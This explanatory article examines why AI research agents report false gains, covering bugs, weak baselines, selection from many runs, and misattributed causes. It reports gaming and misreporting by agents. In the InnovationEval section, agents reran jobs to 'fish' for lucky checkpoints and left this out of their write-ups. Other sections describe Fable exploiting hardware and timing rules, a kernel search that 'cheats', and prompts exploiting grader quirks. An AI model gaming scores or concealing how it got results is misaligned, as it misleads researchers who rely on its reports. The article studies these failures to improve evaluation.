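Most of these bugs would have crashed the run or wasted money. One would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours. Only the last two concern measurement directly, and both were in the agent's own training script, while a separate program that the agent could not edit calculated the official score. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the 14 bugs would have led to 14 reports of false gains. The layers that do nothing are a less obvious risk, because if a run with such a layer scores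 well for some other reason, the agent may credit the layer.

The locked evaluator protected the score from tampering, but the score was still a poor measure. The second system sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its score rose when the books within a cluster were more alike. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by allowing many more clusters. At the deeper levels the clusters shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The code was correct, and so was the reported number. Chandran and colleagues added a constraint and more metrics, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once.

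The gain in the first system looks more reliable. Its measure, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to an earlier purchase. Four weeks of manual engineering had produced a Recall@6 of 3.79%, and the agents raised it to 6.90%. When Chandran and colleagues tested the same model on 11 different dates, the average was 6.18%, so the improvement is 1.63-fold on average and 1.82-fold on the best date. These tests guard against a lucky date but would not reveal a mistake in the evaluator, which was the same on all 11. The online trials that Chandran and colleagues have begun are a better check for such a mistake, because they depend on what customers do.

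### Accident or score-seeking

Some of these faults were plainly accidents. A bug that leaves seven GPUs idle doesn't raise the agent's score, so an agent seeking a higher score would have no reason to write it.

Fable's search for fast machines is at the other end. Its transcripts called this a "machine lottery" and reserved the word "genuine" for improvements to the algorithm or the kernels, so it evidently distinguished the two. The researchers had the impression that Fable knew these changes were not real gains in training efficiency but did not consider them cheating. It openly presented preparing images outside the timed period as one of its main techniques, which looks more like a misreading of the rules than an attempt to hide something.

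The instructions mattered too. In several runs, Fable finished what it considered its legitimate work, received an automatic message to keep improving its score, and only then turned to tricks with the hardware. In its best run, this happened with half the token budget left. An agent that was allowed to stop might have used fewer of these tricks, though the researchers did not test that.

Intent is harder to judge in the case of the AI CUDA Engineer. Sakana writes that the system found a way to "cheat", but the search could have produced the same result without any model intending it. Language models write many faulty kernels by accident. The search discards those that fail the correctness check, but a faulty kernel that passes gets a high score and becomes an example for the next round.

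The surviving bugs tend to raise scores, but that is poor evidence that the agent introduced them deliberately. Accidental bugs should lower scores at least as often as they raise them, but the search loop discards the ones that lower scores, so the winning programs will mostly contain bugs in the agent's favour even if every one was an accident. To tell whether a bug was deliberate, a checker would need the rejected candidates and the agent's reasoning from when it wrote the code. Even that reasoning is imperfect evidence if the model misdescribes its own results.

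A kernel that skips its work is no faster, whether the agent intended the skip or not, but intent does affect the repair. If the fault was an accident, fixing the bug and adding a test for it will usually be enough. An agent that is looking for a higher score by any route will probably find another fault to exploit, so the final measurement has to use tests that the agent did not have during its search.

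## When does the gain come from a weak or unequal baseline?

Even a scorer that works perfectly can record a false gain if the baseline was not tuned and run as carefully as the new method. A gain is the difference between the two methods' scores, and an agent spends nearly all its effort on raising the new method's score. It often runs the baseline only once, with default settings, and in the e-fold experiment at Siegen the system did not rerun the baseline at all.

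### How a comparison becomes unequal

A baseline is undertuned if nobody has looked for its best settings. An agent may also implement a published method incorrectly, in which case the new method has only outperformed a faulty version of it. The new method may train for longer, use more computing time or have more parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) than the baseline. Or the baseline may be an old record that someone has since broken.

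Unequal tuning alone can turn a worse method into an apparent improvement. In this invented case, the new method is 0.3 points worse than the baseline at every learning rate:

| Learning rate | Baseline accuracy | New method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (default) | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| 0.003 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| 0.01 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| 0.03 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The agent runs the baseline at its default learning rate and gets 70.2. It then tries four learning rates for the new method and reports the best result, 71.7, as a gain of 1.5 points. With the same four learning rates, the baseline would have reached 72.0, so the claimed gain comes entirely from the better learning rate.

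Equal treatment is sometimes hard to define. Giving two methods four tuning trials each is fair only if they have about the same number of settings that matter. Models with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of time to train, so a comparison that equalises parameter count may leave training time unequal, and vice versa.

### Which baseline, and how old?

The size of a gain depends heavily on the baseline the agent chooses. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that he built and ran as an independent researcher. One of its tasks was qubit routing. Many quantum computers can only combine neighbouring qubits, so a compiler has to add gates that move data around, and fewer added gates are better. The agents' routing programs look very different depending on the comparison:

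| Compared with | Baseline's added gates | Agents' added gates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE, a widely used routing method (26 circuits) | 68,559 | 12,087 | 82% |
| pytket, a current compiler (26 circuits) | 35,685 | 12,087 | 66% |
| Best published counts (15 circuits) | 13,044 | 9,312 | 29% |

Even the 29% comes from unequal conditions. The agents' programs spent between a few minutes and an hour on each circuit, while the standard compilers needed seconds to minutes. Ganesan acknowledges this and does not present the result as a fair comparison of algorithms. He also reports a 77.7% cut in the energy per operation of an open chip design, but the baseline was the original design, which nobody had optimised by hand. On another task, he found that within one session the agent could match any reference solution produced by a simple hand-written search, so beating such a reference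 is weak evidence of a discovery.

The same system nearly claimed an improvement over an out-of-date mathematical record. In October 2026, Ganesan told it to find an open problem and improve on the best known result, and then did not intervene. One agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes, which is to find as many 16-bit words as possible such that no two can become identical when each loses two bits. The agent cited a 215-word code from a 2026 paper as the record.

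Before the search began, a second agent audited the task. It looked beyond the papers and found a public leaderboard with codes of 216 to 223 words. It downloaded the largest code and confirmed that it was valid, and the first agent then corrected the record to 223. The search found nothing larger, and the system reported a tie.

Without the audit, a code of 216 words would have passed as a new record. The code would have been valid and the count correct, so checking the agent's own work would not have revealed a problem. Ganesan writes that the system would have "beaten" 215 in this way. That is plausible, but nobody ran the search to see whether it could get from its starting point, a public code of 208 words, to 216.

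In an earlier project on quantum communication, the outdated record came from a catalogue, which listed 0.2598 as the highest noise level at which private communication was known to be possible. The agents found explicit examples up to 0.2847. Ganesan then checked the literature himself and found that existing results already implied about 0.2915. A single author's account of his own system can't show how many other outdated records he and his agents both missed.

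### Fifty attempts against one

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe an agent they built that receives one published method with its code and tries to improve on it. After writing a first working version of its idea, the agent revises it for up to 50 rounds and stops as soon as a version beats the baseline. The workflow has no matching search for better baseline settings.

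This is less unfair than the invented example, because the researchers who published the baseline presumably tuned it. But a search that stops at the first idea to beat the baseline will tend to produce small gains. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper to get one that worked, and they concede that the gains were not substantial. They also think some of the successful changes may have worked only by chance.

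Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are both the main authors and the reviewers. The reviewers objected that each paper compared its method with only one baseline. Miyai and colleagues agree, but they say autonomous systems cannot yet choose other methods and reproduce them accurately. If so, an agent told to add more baselines may add broken ones, which could make the comparison worse.

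The agent also gave some of its new methods information that the baseline did not have. The task was to detect unfamiliar images, meaning those that belong to none of a set of known classes. The evaluation code processes images in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The baseline scores each image separately, but the agent often wrote methods that adjusted each score using the average of its batch.

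To see why this is invalid, suppose that familiar images score 0.60 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.55, with so much overlap that a single score is weak evidence of which kind an image is. The average of a hundred scores can still show quite reliably whether a batch contains familiar or unfamiliar images. A method that uses this average can thus separate the two groups because the test files are arranged in batches of one kind, and it would lose the advantage if each batch contained both.

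Miyai and colleagues write that human experts would recognise this mistake at once, and Miyai had helped develop the baseline in question. They found no method of this kind in the three papers they released. But they chose those three from 18 themselves, and the evidence on what went wrong with the rest comes only from them.

### MLS-Bench: the same conditions for both sides

An outside evaluator can remove many of these advantages before an agent starts. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) contains 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent must improve one component, such as a loss function or an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training). The agent receives the code and scores of human-designed baselines, normally at least three, including the strongest the researchers could reproduce.

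The agent can edit only the part of the code that contains the component. Lyu and colleagues made this region just large enough to hold every baseline. The agent cannot change the evaluation program, and it must keep shared settings, such as the number of passes through the data, within fixed ranges. It can change settings that belong to the method, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers.

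To guard against faulty reimplementations, Lyu and colleagues wrote each baseline inside the editable region and required it to reproduce its published performance. If a baseline did not, they rejected the task and revised it. Where they shrank an experiment to save computing time, the baselines had to keep their published ranking. On tasks where the agent can alter the model itself, the evaluator also counts the trainable parameters and rejects any model that exceeds a capacity budget.

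Scores run from 0 to 100. On each metric, the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 50. Every task has several test settings, and its score is the geometric mean across them, so a method that fails in one setting can't make up for it in another. The best human method averages 42.6 rather than 50 because different baselines win on different metrics and settings.

Each agent could take 20 actions, including up to three test runs:

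| Model | Average score after first test | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | | 42.6 |

Of the 60 final area averages (five models in 12 areas), six, or 10%, match or exceed the human figure. Three of the six are in optimization and theory. Gemini's average in language models is only 0.1 points above the human figure. Each average covers all the tasks in an area, so the 10% is not the share of individual tasks on which an agent matched the human method. An agent may have beaten the human method on some tasks in areas where its average was low.

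The results show that apparent wins become much rarer when the baseline works properly and the agent can't simply use a bigger model or longer training. They don't show that these models could never beat the baselines, because the conditions were equal for training and model size but not for research effort. People had developed and refined the baselines over months or years, while an agent had three tests. All five models also have newer successors.

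Lyu and colleagues removed the capacity budget on four tasks in computer vision and reinforcement learning to test its effect. Some agents then submitted larger models, and some of those models beat the best human method. The average score did not consistently rise, so larger models did not reliably win. But when a larger model did win, a report that compared only the scores would have credited the new method with a gain that came at least partly from size.

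In the test without the budget, the agents also received shorter instructions on novelty and parameter limits, and this change in wording may explain some of the larger models. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, which tended to lower their scores because the agents made changes that had little to do with the task.

Some agents also scored higher by tuning. On four tasks, Lyu and colleagues compared the usual prompt, which asks for a new method, with one that asks for engineering improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, but the other models did better with the engineering prompt, which left them free to tune. Experts who read the submissions found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search for better settings and describe the result as a new method. This gains little over a tuned baseline, but if the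 baseline is undertuned, it would produce a higher score and a misleading explanation for it.

### ResearchGym: one win in 15 runs

A similar test with fewer tasks and longer runs had an even lower success rate. In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods each paper had compared against. To check that the stripped-down code still worked, they put each missing method back and confirmed that it scored about what its paper had reported.

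An agent running on GPT-5 then had to beat the strongest remaining baseline. It had three runs per task, each with 12 hours and $10 of model use. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, or 6.7% (95% interval about 1% to 30%, assuming independent runs).

Even the one success is debatable. The task was to explain a model's predictions on time series, and the main measure had two versions. The agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448 on the first version, and 0.525 against 0.573 on the second. The reported improvement of 11.5% matches the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. On the first version, the agent also beat the removed human method, which scored 0.463, so a report that gave only that version would show a large gain and no loss.

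The choice of comparison can also hide a failure. On a continual learning task (training a model on new material without losing the old), the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, below the 86.8% scored by the baseline already in its files. Comparing the agent only with the removed method would hide this, because 80.4% is 91% of that method's accuracy and so sounds close.

In another experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea behind the removed method. On the continual-learning task, the agent wrote what they considered a faithful version, which scored 78.5%, compared with 88.0% for the original. The hint contained no code or settings, so this was harder than reproducing a method from a full paper. The result still shows how weak a baseline can be when an agent writes it itself. An agent that used this version as its baseline could have reported a gain of nine points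 without improving on the original.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, usually with twice the time and money. They do not report how often these agents beat the baseline, but they give each score as a percentage of the removed method's score. The baselines score between about 83% and 99% on that scale. By this comparison, neither agent beat the baseline on any of the five tasks, although Claude Code came within half a percentage point on continual learning.

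### A baseline measured again

Agents from the summer of 2026 have beaten a well-tuned baseline by a wide margin on at least one narrow task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers 153 agent runs with 18 models on a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access, and some runs lasted more than a week.

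The contest's leaderboard had accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps. Prime Intellect applied a stricter rule, which required an average loss below 3.27859 across eight fixed seeds. The same baseline needed 3,290 steps to pass under that rule. If the agents had competed under the leaderboard's rule against a baseline of 3,290, an agent that changed nothing could have claimed a gain of 40 steps.

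The agents' best results passed the same eight-run test:

| Model | Fewest steps | Saved against 3,290 | Saved against 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 564 | 524 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 370 | 330 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 360 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 272 | 232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 248 | 208 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 56 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 50 | 10 |

The right comparison is with 3,290, because the agents and the baseline are then measured by the same test. The choice of baseline makes little difference for Fable, but Kimi K2.7's gain is either 50 steps or 10 depending on which is used. GLM 5.3 was the only model listed without a validated record.

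These gains improve on the baseline but not on the best known method. The human record stood at 2,600 steps, in a submission still awaiting review, and no agent reached it. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the changes that worked resembled published ones. The contest also measures steps rather than time, so a change that makes every step slower can still win.

The comparison between the agents is less even than their comparison with the baseline. Fable took 8.7 days to reach its best result and Opus 5 took 2.9. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model and, after about a day, continued only the most promising one. It also compared the models on equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text, and Fable and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The order of those two is less certain, because Fable was 35 steps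 ahead after 24 hours, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54.

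## How much of a reported gain is chance and selection?

A second attempt could easily reverse Fable's 35-step lead over Opus 5. Ordinary training runs vary too, because changing the seed makes the finished model slightly better or worse. Using the same seed for every variant doesn't remove this variation, because almost any edit to the code randomly changes the results as a new seed would.

Random variation alone makes a single comparison unreliable, but it is as likely to hide a gain as to create one. Selection biases reported gains upward, because an agent that tries many variants and reports the highest score will tend to report a lucky run. The size of this selection effect depends mainly on how much scores vary and how many runs the agent chooses from.

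### The best of twenty runs

Suppose an agent tests 20 variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline. It runs each once, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. The best of the 20 scores will, on average, be 0.93 points (1.87 standard deviations) above the variants' shared mean by chance alone.

If 20 variants have no real effect, and each of them and the baseline is run once, all 21 runs are equally likely to score highest. The baseline therefore has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, and at least one variant will beat it about 95% of the time.

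| Equally good variants, one run each | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Five attempts already produce 0.58 points of bias, while going from 50 attempts to 100 adds only 0.13. An agent can therefore report a false gain after a small search, and halving a large search reduces the bias only slightly.

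Repeating runs reduces the noise, but slowly. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, five seeds each for the new method and the baseline give a standard error of the difference of 0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.32 points. The 95% interval is about 2.3 times that in each direction, or roughly plus or minus 0.7 points, because the agent also has to estimate the spread from the same ten runs. A measured gain of 0.5 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 1.2. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.2 would take about 48 seeds for each method.

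### Why a confirmation run removes the bias

A variant's score in the search is its true quality plus luck. The luck averages zero across all 20 variants, but it averages 0.93 points for the winner, because picking the highest score favors variants with good luck. A confirmation run scores the winner again, with new luck that had no effect on the choice. This new luck averages zero, so the new score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality.

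Retesting only the winner and the baseline also takes fewer runs than repeating every variant. Running all 20 variants on five seeds each would take 100 runs and still leave a bias of about 0.42 points, because the best average is also partly luck. Running each variant once, then giving the winner and the baseline five fresh runs each, takes 30 runs and leaves no selection bias in the reported gain, though the search may still have picked the wrong variant.

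The agent has to report the confirmation result whatever it is. If it confirms five equally good finalists with one run each and reports the best, it reintroduces 0.58 points of bias. New seeds also don't help if the search has adapted to the test data. A variant that happens to suit a particular set of 1,000 test questions keeps that advantage on every seed, and only unseen questions remove it.

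Reporting the number of attempts is useful but doesn't correct the gain. In two invented searches, an agent tries 20 variants and finds a best score 1.32 points above the average:

| | All variants equally good | Variants differ in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected lead of the best of 20 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
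| Expected lead of the same variant in confirmation runs | 0 | 0.66 |

"Best of 20, gain of 1.32 points" describes both searches accurately, even though the gain is all luck in one and half real in the other. A reader could tell them apart with a good estimate of the seed variation, which the number of attempts doesn't provide. What counts as an attempt is also unclear. Twenty near-copies of one program may share much of their luck, and an agent that saves 30 checkpoints during one training run and reports the best has chosen among 30 candidates from a single run.

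The count does allow a cautious significance test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect. Multiplying the winner's p-value by 20 accounts for the 20 chances of a lucky result. This tests whether there is any gain but doesn't estimate its size.

### InnovationEval

Agents have exploited this kind of luck, apparently knowingly. The clearest case comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Owen (2026) presents the early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise them in an article with the same title.

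The test measures whether an agent can independently find a method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The agents had to invent their own post-training technique and beat a strong existing baseline. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to eight GPUs for about 16 days, and no internet access.

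Fable's technique did not improve performance. Sol's recovered 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task, the share fell to 15%. Some of that drop reflects the slower training, so the drop isn't a measure of selection. Sol appears to have got its small gain by copying earlier methods it had access to.

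Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training jobs and took advantage of the random differences between them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Choosing separately for each dataset makes the bias worse. With 20 identical runs, four datasets and independent noise of 0.5 points on each, choosing the run with the best average inflates that average by about 0.47 points. Choosing the best run for each dataset inflates it by about 0.93 points, and the four scores may come from different trained models.

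According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye excluded the improvements that came from the reruns, but they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

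Careful researchers also repeat nearly identical runs to find out how much scores vary, so the reruns themselves were not a mistake. The agents' mistake was to report the maximum without saying how they had obtained it. If they had reported the average of all their reruns alongside repeated baseline runs, the same GPU time would have produced good evidence that the methods did little.

Both write-ups were also misleading in a way that rerunning the code wouldn't reveal. They described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence might find few false statements and still believe that a new method worked.

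The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, though under easier conditions, since both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention this basis, even though it had searched for "SDPO" in the starting code. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments and presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change accounted for little of its score. Neither model matched the original paper's results.

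InnovationEval is strong evidence that these agents can present lucky results as progress, because Owen and Bye have the reruns, the transcripts and the write-ups. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents do this, because it covers one research problem and the agents were under pressure to show a gain they hadn't found. The shares of 35% and 15% also depend on SDPO's published gain, which luck may have inflated, since human researchers select good runs too. If so, the agents recovered somewhat more than 35% and 15% of the true gain.

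### Autoresearch and the seed change

A loop that keeps whatever scores higher can accumulate lucky results even if no agent intends it. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, gives each experiment five minutes. *A Evolve Training* describes its set-up as a single script on a single GPU with one metric.

A loop that runs five-minute experiments can complete about 96 in an eight-hour night. If none of the 96 changes has any effect, the first still has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting run, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. These chances add up to about four changes that the loop keeps as improvements. The best recorded score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, and a chart of it will show a series of upward steps.

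A lucky record also makes real improvements harder to detect. If the record is 2.5 standard deviations above the program's true average, a change that raises that average by one standard deviation will beat the record in only about 7% of single runs. The loop will usually discard the change and log it as a failure. Rerunning the current best program alongside each new candidate would prevent this but double the number of runs.

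At least some of autoresearch's gains came from luck. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that the successful changes included new constants for AdamW (a standard optimizer), a multiplier in one of the model's normalisation steps, and even changes to the random seed. It also quotes Karpathy as writing that the work is not yet groundbreaking research but "all the adjustments are 'real'".

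The lower error from a seed change will appear again whenever someone runs the same program with the same seed on the same kind of machine. But it is not an improvement to the method, because the next seed will give a different score. Exact reproduction can therefore confirm a gain that is due entirely to luck. Changes like those to the AdamW constants and the multiplier often do improve training, but a single five-minute run can't show that these did.

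Applying the kept changes to a larger model is a useful further test. A seed that was lucky for a small model gives no advantage to a larger one, which has different weights to initialise. A change that helps both models is therefore probably a real improvement, but one that fails on the larger model may still have helped the small one, because the best settings often depend on model size.

Confirming a gain is also quick with such short runs. Five fresh runs of the final program and five of the starting program would take 50 minutes. Confirmation is much harder in large-scale training. The system in *A Evolve Training* works with multi-week training runs and gets feedback hours or days after each trial, so its developers have to spread their budget over a few hypotheses.

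### A selector no better than a coin flip

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how badly noise can disrupt this kind of loop. They studied systems that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored instructions (called skills) or supporting code, without changing the language model. One part of the system proposes changes, and another keeps those that score higher. They hypothesize that such systems stall because good proposals exist but the scores are too noisy to identify them.

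Two sources of variation can affect a reported gain. Evaluation noise, σ, is how much the score changes when the same finished agent retakes the same test. Run-to-run variation, τ, is how much the true quality of the finished agents differs when the whole improvement process is repeated. To show that one particular prompt beats the original, a gain only has to be distinguishable from σ, but to show that one improvement method beats another, it has to be distinguishable from both, because each new run of a method produces a different prompt.

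For a true difference Δ between two methods, the number of complete runs each method needs is about

N ≈ 15.7 × (τ² + σ²) / Δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same formula applies to the training example with τ = 0, because the two programs are fixed. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points and the true gain is also 0.5 points, each program needs about 16 seeds.

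Most published comparisons use too few runs to distinguish a real gain from chance. In 171 results from nine papers, Zeng and colleagues found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one run of the improvement process. Detecting a lead of 3.4 points would take about 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, running each of four methods once identifies the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

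Zeng and colleagues tested 100 proposed skills, running each one 16 times on each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. A random skill succeeded in 49.2% of attempts. Choosing the best skill for each task appeared to raise this to 61.8%, a gain of 12.6 points. But they calculated that if all 100 skills were equally good, the same procedure would still show a gain of about nine points by luck alone. The observed gain was only about 3.3 points larger than that.

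A single skill reportedly reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the highest of 100 scores, each from 160 attempts. If each attempt independently had about an even chance of success, the best of 100 identical skills would score about 10 points above the average by luck. The actual effect of luck is smaller, because some tasks are easier than others and their results vary less, but it could still account for much of the 8.3 points. The modest 3.3-point gap is therefore better support for the claim that useful proposals exist.

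The evidence that selection fails is stronger. On another pool of 100 skills, a selector given one attempt per skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models given the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. Zeng and colleagues then retested every intermediate version from 16 complete improvement runs, using eight attempts per task instead of one. The scores recorded during the runs had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the change in the retested scores ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

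A gain too large to be explained by chance can still be false. Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause of some published gains of 10 to 40 points, which were far too large to be luck. Adding just one sentence from the improved prompt to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

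The study took 1,030 complete improvement runs, more than two million test attempts and over ten million calls to language models, so few developers could repeat it for each new method. Its most striking results, on selecting between skills and on vanishing gains, come from Terminal-Bench alone. Zeng and colleagues studied only systems with fixed model weights, and they leave open whether the same limit applies to agents that evolve programs with a repeatable score, such as GPU kernels. A research agent that changes training code falls between these cases. Its scores vary with the seed, but in many tasks they vary less than Terminal-Bench scores do, and some of the changes it tries are large.

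### Replaying the agent

Confirming a result requires fresh runs or fresh data, which are sometimes unavailable. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) propose a correction for cases where an agent has already chosen its analysis by looking at the only data available. They address hypothesis testing in fields such as economics, where nobody can collect another sample from the past.

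Four agents received simulated data in which every true effect was zero, along with a request for "one compelling, defensible finding". They reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. A single test chosen in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. An agent that ran independent tests and reported any that succeeded would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. The request asked for something compelling, so these rates may not hold under a more neutral request.

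The correction works because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. Suppose the agent has reported an analysis with a p-value of u.

1. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the full set.
2. The agent's original code runs on each subsample and produces a p-value. This sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, with a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable ones.
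3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, and chooses an analysis. The researcher repeats this on subsamples of both kinds.
4. The researcher records how often the agent picks the original analysis again on favourable subsamples (a₁) and on unfavourable ones (a₀).

The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the agent chooses the same analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable subsamples, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value doesn't change. In an invented example, an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and picks the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples but only 25% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.069, about 2.3 times as large, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

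In simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. They also applied it to data from two published studies. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known economics paper, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it did not search for a good result therefore appears to be poor evidence that it didn't.

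The agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, using methods similar to multiplying a p-value by 20. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not restore valid results for a given analysis. The agent decides which tests to count after seeing the data, so the number it corrects for is partly a result of the search.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The p-value must be one that would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance, and the units in the data must be independent of each other. The person giving the instructions must not have revised them after seeing results. The agent's tendency to favour good results must be about the same on small subsamples as on the full data, at least as the samples grow. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for the replays to measure the rate, which it may not do when given an open-ended request such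 as "find me something interesting".

Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and correctly judges whether two analyses match. InnovationEval's results may make these assumptions seem strong, but the method needs only a description of the final analysis, not the agent's account of how many others it tried. A researcher can check that description against the code, whereas a search the agent doesn't report may not appear in either.

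The replays take most of the time. Rerunning the chosen analysis is quick, but in some of the experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore sort the subsamples into two groups before running the agent, then use a small pilot to decide how many replays each group gets. This achieved the same precision with one-third to one-fifth as many replays.

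In most machine-learning research, replaying the search would take far more compute than running the winning method and the baseline a few more times with fresh seeds, which would measure the gain directly. Forty replays of a search that used 3,000 GPU-hours, as in InnovationEval, would take up to 120,000 GPU-hours, and the confirmation runs would take a small fraction of that. Replay makes more sense when the search takes little compute but the data are fixed, for example when an agent analyses an existing set of experiment logs to argue that one training method is better than another.

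## If performance did improve, was the named change the cause?

A gain can persist with fresh seeds and against a well-tuned baseline, yet have a different cause from the one given in the agent's report. Confirmation runs don't reveal this because they rerun the whole program, including any changes the agent didn't credit.

### The dual-scale denoising paper

When Lu and colleagues introduced The AI Scientist, they closely examined *DualScale Diffusion*, a paper the system had written using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper is about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Its models were tiny and generated points on a plane that should together form a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur.

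The AI Scientist argued that a denoising network has to capture both the overall shape and the fine detail, which is hard for a single network. It therefore built two branches. The "global" branch receives a point's two coordinates, and the "local" branch receives those coordinates upscaled to four numbers, which should bring out the detail. A small additional network sets the weight of each branch at each denoising step. The paper calls this adaptive weighting its key innovation.

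On the dinosaur dataset, the error fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points is from the real one. Lu and colleagues compared the paper's main figures with the logs and found that they matched exactly.

But the code doesn't do what the explanation requires. It computes four upscaled numbers and uses only the first two in the local branch. Each is a weighted sum of the original coordinates plus a constant, so the local branch receives the same point in a different coordinate system. Using all four wouldn't have added information, since they all come from the same two coordinates. The upscaling layer could still have learned to magnify the coordinates, which would make the branch more sensitive to small differences, so the error doesn't prove that the branch missed the detail. But little in the design makes one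 branch local and the other global.

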